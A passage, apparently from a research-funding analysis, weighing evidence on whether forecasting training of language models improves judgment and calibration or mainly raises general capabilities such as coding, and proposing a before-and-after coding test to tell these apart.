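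Searching well is useful for many jobs besides forecasting, so it matters how much of the gain comes from better search. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the articles a model had found before and after training, then had several models forecast from those articles without searching. The articles found after training improved the other models' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So roughly four-fifths of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is judgment in the sense used here.

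Some of the improvement carries over to other tasks, and much of that is better calibration. Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting model was also better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. A developer could use this to make a model answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that training on yes-or-no forecasts also helped with other kinds of forecasting questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that directly rewarding calibration improved it on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects without much loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

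Ye and colleagues found a similar split in a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question and normally divides each reward by how much the rewards vary. Removing that division improved the model's probabilities but did not significantly change how often its top answer was right. A change like this is close to ideal for a funder because it improves judgment while leaving that measure of skill about the same.

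The strongest evidence for the worry comes from research outside forecasting. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training a model on maths problems raised its score on a programming test by 24 points, and training on web questions raised it by 26, although neither set contained much programming. Training on forecasts might do the same. The effect would probably be smaller in a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning, as the leading companies' models have. Keeping agents out of this work, as Coefficient Giving hoped to do, is also hard now that researchers train forecasting models to run their own searches.

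A more direct check would be to run the same coding tests on a model before and after forecasting training. If calibration improved by as much as it does in six months of general progress, but coding by only two weeks' worth, the funder would have paid mostly for better judgment. If both improved by six months' worth, the funder would have paid for a generally better model. Chandak et al. and Turtel et al. have released their trained models, so anyone could make this comparison for little more than the cost of running the tests.
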